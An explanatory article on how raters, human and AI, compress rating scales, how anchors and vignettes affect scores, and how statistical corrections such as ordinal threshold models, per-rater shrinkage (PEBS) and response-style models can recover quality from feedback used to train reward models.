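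Better wording may help. In earlier studies, older people rated vignettes harshly, apparently because they imagined someone younger, and the adjusted results then implied that health doesn't decline with age. Grol-Prokopczyk found in an experiment with 1,765 Americans that making the characters' ages more prominent improved response consistency. But *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* describes a conflict between the two assumptions. More detail helps respondents understand a vignette in the same way, but it can also make the character less like the respondent, who may then apply a different standard. Vignettes also lengthen a survey, which is one reason *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tried pictures instead.

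Response consistency should be easier to achieve in feedback on AI outputs, because raters don't judge themselves. A few sample answers that every rater scores could serve as the vignettes. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a related idea to AI judges of hate speech. It fixes the severity of each comment at the value estimated from human ratings, then places the AI judges on that scale.

### Scores drift toward the anchor

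Even a number that people know is random can shift their judgments. In *Perceptual anchoring effects*, Garcia-Marques and Fernandes (2023) showed 75 students pictures such as a building with some of its windows lit. The percentage shown ranged from 20 to 80. The students first said whether it was above or below an anchor, described as a "randomly selected value" and also between 20 and 80, and then typed an estimate. Each student did this 343 times, covering all 49 combinations of seven percentages and seven anchors.

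Higher anchors led to higher estimates. The many trials made it possible to separate *response bias*, which shifts all the estimates up or down, from *sensitivity*, which is how steeply estimates rise with the true percentage. On a measure of effect size from 0 to 1, the anchor's effect was 0.60 on bias and 0.12 on sensitivity. Students were least sensitive after medium-sized anchors.

A steady pull toward the anchor would mainly produce the first effect. With a weight of 0.1 on the anchor, a true 50% becomes 47% after an anchor of 20 and 53% after an anchor of 80, while the slope is 0.9 in both cases. Every trial had an anchor, so the study can't show how much steeper the slope would have been without one.

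For the same reason, a single scored example is risky. If a rater sees one answer with a score of 3 and drifts toward that score, good answers lose points and bad ones gain them, so the ratings are compressed. Three of the five AI judges that Li and colleagues tested gave scores close to that of a sample answer. Examples at every level, like those in the clock-drawing study, at least don't favour one part of the scale.

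Drift toward an anchor can also be mistaken for reliability, because raters who all move toward the same number will agree more, whether or not that number is right. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) found that people rating chatbots were generally more consistent when shown an anchor, although in one setup their readability ratings were more consistent without one.

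### Anchors for AI outputs

Recent studies of AI raters mostly measure agreement, which leaves the same doubt. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) had eight language models from seven laboratories place political actors on various scales. The models saw only the two ends of each scale in one round and also saw written definitions in another. The definitions reduced the average gap between two models from 2.43 to 2.12 points.

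The paper acknowledges that the models may have moved toward the rubric rather than the truth. Compression could also have narrowed the gaps, since they would have shrunk by the same amount if every model's scores had moved 13% closer to the middle. But uniform compression can't be the whole explanation, because it leaves correlations unchanged, and the correlation between Gemini and Grok rose from 0.81 to 0.89.

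A judge given a rubric may still leave some levels unused. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), annotators sorted a model's revised answers with five labels. In 50 judgments, an AI annotator used only three labels, never choosing "degraded" or "already correct", while one person used four and another used all five. The sample is small, and the two people also disagreed about where one label ended and the next began.

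Newcomers can learn to apply a detailed rubric well. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two people recruited online studied descriptions of each level and worked examples, completed a comprehension check, and then scored 191 pieces of AI advice. Their agreement on three scales was 0.89, 0.89 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect, and they agreed about as well with the researchers who had written the rubric. However, raters who learn the same standard can also compress the scale in the same way.

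Researchers could test whether anchors reduce compression by randomly assigning raters to score answers of known quality with or without anchors, then comparing the slopes of ratings against quality. Changing the length of the scale is a simpler option. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 and found that AI judges and people agreed most on 0–5, though this result, too, is about agreement rather than how much of the scale raters used.

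The table compares anchored ratings with the two other formats:

| | Absolute | Pairwise | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | An item's place on the rater's own scale | Which item is better, and by how much relative to the noise in choices | An item's place relative to shared descriptions or examples |
| Known distortions | Compression, stretching to fill the scale, response styles | Shifts in memory of the first item; AI judges swayed by style | Drift toward the anchor, matching the reference, continued influence of the other items |
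| Cost | One judgment per item | Up to 55 judgments for 11 items, fewer with sampling | One judgment per item, plus designing anchors, training raters and rating extra items |
| Strength of the evidence | Strong that scores depend on the rater and the other items | Good that people often judge small differences more accurately; mixed for AI judges | Good that shared items expose differences between raters; weak that anchors reduce compression |

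## Can compression be corrected after the ratings are collected?

Researchers can partly correct compression. If they know how a rater compressed the scale, they can stretch the ratings back out, and statistical models can estimate some of the compression from the ratings themselves. But stretching the ratings also stretches their noise, and no formula can separate two items that have identical labels.

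The rater from the opening example gives an item an average rating of 0.8 + 0.68 × quality. Reversing that line gives

estimated quality = (rating − 0.8) / 0.68

The correction changes a rating of 3.52 to 4 and a rating of 4.2 to 5. If repeated ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 0.5, the corrected scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 / 0.68 = 0.74. The gaps between items grow by the same factor as the noise, so the better of two items gets the higher score exactly as often as it did before the correction.

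Correcting ratings with the wrong slope can make them less accurate. In the earlier example of regression dilution, noisy labels led to a fitted line of 1 + 2/3 × label for a perfect rater. Reversing that line would turn the rater's correct ratings of 1 and 5 into 0 and 6.

Rounding destroys information that a formula can't recover. For example, the earlier rater with a slope of 0.5 around 3 rated items worth 3.2 and 3.9 both as 3. Extra raters help only if their impressions differ a little, because even a thousand raters with identical impressions would all answer 3. If many raters share this slope and their impressions vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 before rounding, the two items' rounded ratings average 3.10 and 3.45. Doubling each average's distance from 3 then restores 3.2 and 3.9.

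### Using items with known values

Perception researchers usually know the true value of every item, so they can measure the slope directly. Aston and colleagues needed the slope to study whether people combine sight and hearing to locate things more precisely. The usual test compares the scatter of people's answers when they use one sense with the scatter when they use both, but compression also changes the scatter.

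In one invented case from Aston and colleagues, an observer's perceptual noise has a variance of 4 and the slope is 0.5. The variance of the raw errors is over 150 because it includes the pull toward the centre. The variance around the fitted line is only 1, because halving every estimate's distance from the centre also halves the noise's standard deviation. Dividing 1 by the squared slope, 0.25, recovers the true variance of 4.

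They then reanalysed data from 68 children aged 7 to 10, who clicked where they thought a sound, an image or both had come from. The average slope was 0.72 for images, 0.78 for sounds and 0.88 for both together. The children were more precise with both senses than with their better single sense, but the size of this advantage depended on the measure of precision:

| Measure of scatter | Advantage of using both senses, in standard deviations | Children who showed it |
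|---|---|---|
| Variance of raw errors | 0.72 | 78% |
| Variance around the fitted line | 0.27 | 60% |
| Variance around the line, divided by squared slope | 0.41 | 82% |

The correction assumes that the noise entered before the compression. Noise that comes later, such as a slip of the hand, isn't compressed, so dividing by the squared slope inflates it. A hand-movement variance of 1 becomes 1.93 at a slope of 0.72 but 1.29 at 0.88, which exaggerates the advantage of using both senses. Aston and colleagues argue that this can't create an advantage where none exists, because equally precise perception would give equal slopes. That holds only if precision alone determines the slope, but a child who was more willing to click near the edges when using both senses would also have a higher slope in that condition.

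The same correction helps compare raters. Suppose one AI judge has a slope of 0.5 and its repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, while another has a slope of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The first looks more consistent. Dividing each standard deviation by its judge's slope gives 0.80 and 0.63, so the second judge separates good answers from bad ones better.

### Learning the thresholds between categories

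Without known values, researchers can still estimate where raters switch from one category to the next. The *ordered logit* model gives each item a position q on a hidden scale and gives the raters a threshold t between each pair of neighbouring categories:

P(rating is k or lower) = 1 / (1 + e^−(t_k − q))

The chance of a rating of exactly k is this probability minus the same probability for k − 1. Suppose two groups rate an item at q = 2 on a 5-point scale. The cautious group's thresholds are twice as far from the centre:

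| Thresholds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 3% | 5% | 11% | 20% | 62% | 4.33 |
| −3, −1, 1, 3 (cautious) | 1% | 4% | 22% | 46% | 27% | 3.95 |

The groups' average ratings differ, but the model estimates the same position for the item from both. The item's position is the top threshold plus the log-odds of a 5, which is 1.5 + log(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 2 for the first group and 3 + log(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ 2 for the cautious one. To estimate the thresholds, a researcher needs both groups to rate the same items or random samples from the same set of items. Otherwise, cautious raters and mediocre items would produce the same data.

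Taylor and colleagues simulated five patterns of thresholds, including one that favours the centre and one that favours the ends. A hidden value of 2.5 became a rating of 3, 4 or 5, depending on the pattern. Their models, which also allow for differences between raters, recovered the items' positions with much less distortion than average ratings did.

The estimated positions on the hidden scale show which gaps between items are larger, but not how many points out of five an item deserved, because the scale's unit is the noise in people's impressions, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The model also needs raters to use every category if it is to estimate every threshold. In a dataset that Meiser and colleagues analyse, nobody gave one of the questions the lowest of six ratings, so the model could estimate only four of the five thresholds for that question.

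### How much better is "much better"?

Afsharrad and colleagues apply this model to graded comparisons instead of using hand-picked margins, weights or soft labels. Here the hidden position is the difference between two responses' rewards. Six thresholds divide it into seven grades, from −3 (much worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (much better).

Suppose the upper thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and one response scores 2 points higher than the other. The chance that an annotator chooses the top grade, "much better", is 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 2)) = 27%. If annotators become reluctant to choose it, training can raise the top threshold to 4, which lowers the chance to 12% and leaves the score difference at 2. With a fixed margin or soft label for each grade, the milder grades would shrink the difference.

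Afsharrad and colleagues tested two losses. The *negative log-likelihood* is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the annotator's grade. The *all-threshold loss* adds a penalty for each threshold, and the penalty is largest when the reward difference is far on the wrong side of that threshold. They also tried a symmetric version of the likelihood loss, in which the thresholds for "much better" and "much worse" are equally far from zero.

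Both losses need a penalty to keep the rewards and thresholds from growing without limit. Suppose a pair has a reward difference of 2 and the thresholds for its grade are 1 and 3. The probability of that grade is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. Multiplying every reward and threshold by 10 raises it to 0.9999 without changing the ranking. If every training pair is already in its correct interval, this scaling always lowers the loss, so no finite solution minimizes it. A penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds prevents this. Without it, the thresholds kept growing throughout training.

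Besides RewardBench, the researchers used RM-Bench, a similar collection that emphasizes subtle errors and differences in style. Averaging their results over the three language models and two training datasets (HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3) gives:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Weighted | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Learned thresholds, likelihood, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 |
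| Learned thresholds, likelihood, asymmetric | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| Learned thresholds, all-threshold loss | 75.3 | 60.7 |

The symmetric version had the best averages, and it beat all three hand-tuned losses in 7 of the 12 individual comparisons. The other two versions did no better than margins or weights, so learning the thresholds helped only when they were constrained to be symmetric. The advantage was small enough that other random seeds could change some of the rankings.

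The symmetric model also predicted how strongly annotators preferred one response to the other. On HelpSteer3 validation data, it predicted the exact grade about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. Coming within one level is a loose standard, since a model that always predicted "about equal" would meet it for every pair graded −1, 0 or 1.

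Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that developers can't get the same benefit by fitting thresholds to a finished reward model. When they tried this with models trained on the older losses, the best came within one level on 48.7% of the HelpSteer2 test pairs. But they fitted the thresholds to the same pairs the reward models had trained on, where the reward gaps may be unusually large. The model trained with weights gave the exact grade for 27.2% of the training pairs but 10.9% of the test pairs, which is worse than guessing at random among seven grades. Fitting the thresholds to pairs the models hadn't trained on would be a fairer test.

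They also report that the symmetric model's mistakes were much smaller than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model's, with an average reward gap of 0.50 instead of 3.83. Some of that difference may only be a change of units, because the penalty on thresholds also keeps the rewards small. The drop in mistakes on RewardBench, from 433 to 282, is better evidence.

In another experiment, closer to the problem of compression, they shifted training labels by one grade. Performance hardly changed, even when they shifted every label. The average on RewardBench stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 for the original labels. The thresholds seem to have absorbed the shift. However, all annotators share the same thresholds, so the thresholds can't correct for one cautious annotator without affecting the rest.

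*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives a probability to every possible rating of a response on an ordered scale. Training raises the chance that the preferred response has the higher rating. Developers can also label some responses good, normal or bad to tie parts of the scale to those meanings. This supplies the absolute standard that comparisons lack, but it requires collecting more labels.

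### A separate line for each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects raters individually. PEBS stands for "per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage". It starts from a trained reward model and fits a line for each person:

rating = a × reward + b + noise

The slope a shows how strongly a person's ratings respond to the reward, and the offset b captures leniency. A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so PEBS moves each person's slope and offset toward the population's:

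corrected value = ω × person's own value + (1 − ω) × population value

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across people, and V is the sampling variance of the estimate for this person, which falls as they give more ratings. The formula is the same as the one for a Bayesian judge, with people in place of items. Shrinkage compresses a judge's ratings, but here it makes the estimate for each rater more accurate.

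Raj tested the method on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated AI responses from 0 to 100. For offsets, τ² was about 116 and the noise had a standard deviation of 23.5, so V is roughly 552 divided by the number of ratings. For someone with 6 ratings, ω is 0.56, so if their ratings average 10 points above the prediction, PEBS adds 5.6 points to future predictions. With 24 ratings ω is 0.83, and with 144 it is 0.97.

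For the 1,394 people with at least six ratings, the typical error in predicting ratings held back from the fit was:

| Method | Root mean squared error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | baseline |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the gain came from correcting for leniency and harshness. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The overall gain fell to 5.88% when Raj held back whole conversations, a stricter test. On PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%, although correcting only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse.

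The method made predictions worse for 28.1% of the people in PRISM, and it may do the same for someone who rates in an unusual way, because it moves their estimates toward the average. Raj recommends using the population's line until a person has given at least five ratings. Grouping people by age, region or education can't replace individual lines. Of the six characteristics Raj examined, only gender had a statistically clear relationship with the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

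A low slope in PEBS can also reflect different tastes rather than compression. The slope measures how much a person's ratings change with the reward model's scores, not with true quality, so someone who uses the whole scale but has different tastes from the average rater will have a low slope. Raj reports that the slopes in PRISM vary mainly because people value different things. PEBS also can't detect compression that all raters share, because the reward model learned from those same raters.

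### Why the winner doesn't change

A line with a positive slope keeps responses in the same order, so PEBS can't change which of two responses the model predicts a person will prefer. Its accuracy on pairs was 68.34%, the same as with one line for everyone. One of the 1,394 slopes was slightly negative after shrinkage, but this made no difference. A benchmark that only measures how often the model picks the preferred response will show no benefit from such a correction, even when it improves the predicted ratings.

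Correcting for compression can fix ranking errors when ratings from different people are pooled. If a rater who compresses the scale scores the better response and an accurate rater scores the worse one, the better response may get the lower score. Correcting the first rater's slope can put the two in the right order.

The size of a reward gap also affects training. Raj found that the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7% on average, with a median change close to zero. Raj attributes the improvement to a minority of people with unusual offsets, but offsets cancel when one person compares two responses. According to the method's equation, the improvement should therefore come from slopes.

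Raj used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model with the original and the corrected reward. At KL divergences of 1.0 and above, performance collapsed with the original reward but held up with the corrected one, a gap of 2.16 in a judge's scores. This result is encouraging, but changing the reward's slope also changes the effective strength of the drift penalty. Tuning the penalty's weight, β, separately for each reward would show whether the correction did anything that a different β could not.

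PEBS failed badly in some of Raj's other tests. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. With reward models trained to predict coherence, PEBS reduced the error in coherence ratings by 42% for Phi-3-medium-14B but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. The Llama and Yi models gave nearly the same score to every response, which left too little variation to fit a line well. Since attributes are not people, these failures are better evidence about weak reward models than about human raters. On PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error with all three reward models Raj tried.

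Ratings with few categories pose a more direct problem. MultiPref, a set of preferences on a 5-point scale, violates the assumption of normally distributed noise. Raj's formula for forecasting the benefit of PEBS predicted an 18% reduction in error on MultiPref, but the actual reduction was 0.5%.

### Separating style from content

Psychologists have a longer tradition of correcting for individual raters. They use the models described earlier, both *item response models*, which score each category for opinion and style, and tree models, which split an answer into a series of decisions.

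Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger (2026), in *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models*, applied both kinds of model to 477 people's ratings of their own ability to monitor their thinking. The models moved the estimated ability further from the average for people who favoured the middle categories and closer to it for people who avoided them. The two kinds of model gave almost identical estimates, with correlations of 0.997 and 0.993 for the two abilities measured. But the researchers had built them on similar assumptions, so both could be making the same wrong correction.

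Outside evidence is more convincing. In *Validity of Three IRT Models*, Zhang and Wang (2020) analyzed answers from 7,570 students in Germany to nine questions about confidence in learning. They measured each student's extreme style separately, as the share of extreme answers to 60 unrelated questions. The correlation between confidence and extreme style was 0.17 before correction and between −0.03 and 0.04 afterwards in the three models tested. Confidence's correlation with grades hardly changed, from 0.56 to between 0.53 and 0.55. The models removed the influence of style without removing real information about confidence, but they didn't make confidence a better predictor of grades.

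The models measured style itself less well. In a second study, 1,725 students in Shanghai rated their confidence in mathematics on a 4-point scale. The extreme style that the tree model inferred correlated 0.51 with mathematics test scores and only 0.37 with the separate measure of style. Very confident students also give extreme answers, and eight questions on a single topic aren't enough to separate confidence from style. When Zhang and Wang added questions about mathematics anxiety, the correlations became 0.40 with test scores and 0.47 with the style measure. An item response model with continuous style traits did better, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.51.

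Developers collect feedback on AI outputs to learn about the response rather than the rater, but the same confusion can arise. A rater who gives many 5s may tend to choose extreme ratings or may have received excellent responses. Meiser and colleagues recommend items that vary in difficulty and cover more than one trait. For AI feedback, this suggests giving each rater some bad, average and good responses on several topics. They also warn that a wrong model can correct too much or too little, and that standard versions assume a style affects every item equally. But in one long questionnaire, the influence of response styles grew as people went on.

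### What a dataset needs to contain

Each correction depends on information that someone has to record when collecting the ratings:

| Correction | Data it needs | What remains uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by a measured slope | Items whose quality is known independently | Differences lost to rounding |
| Learned thresholds | Ordered grades, with some answers in every category | Differences between raters, if they share thresholds |
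| PEBS | Rater identities, five or more ratings each, a reward model that separates responses | Compression that raters share |
| Response style models | Rater identities, many varied items per rater | Styles that change between items |

Public feedback datasets rarely meet all of these needs. HelpSteer2 has ordered grades, which are enough to learn shared thresholds, but it lacks annotator identities, so nobody can fit a line or a style for each person. PRISM has stable identities, but people rated responses in their own conversations, so a person's high average could come from leniency or from easier questions. In PluriHarms, 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts once, which makes raters much easier to compare.

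These three datasets contain only human judgments, so analysts can't use them to detect compression that all raters share. Developers could make future datasets easier to correct by giving each rater a permanent anonymous ID and including a few responses with a known number of errors. Asking raters to score some of those responses again later would also show how much of the variation in a rater's scores is noise.
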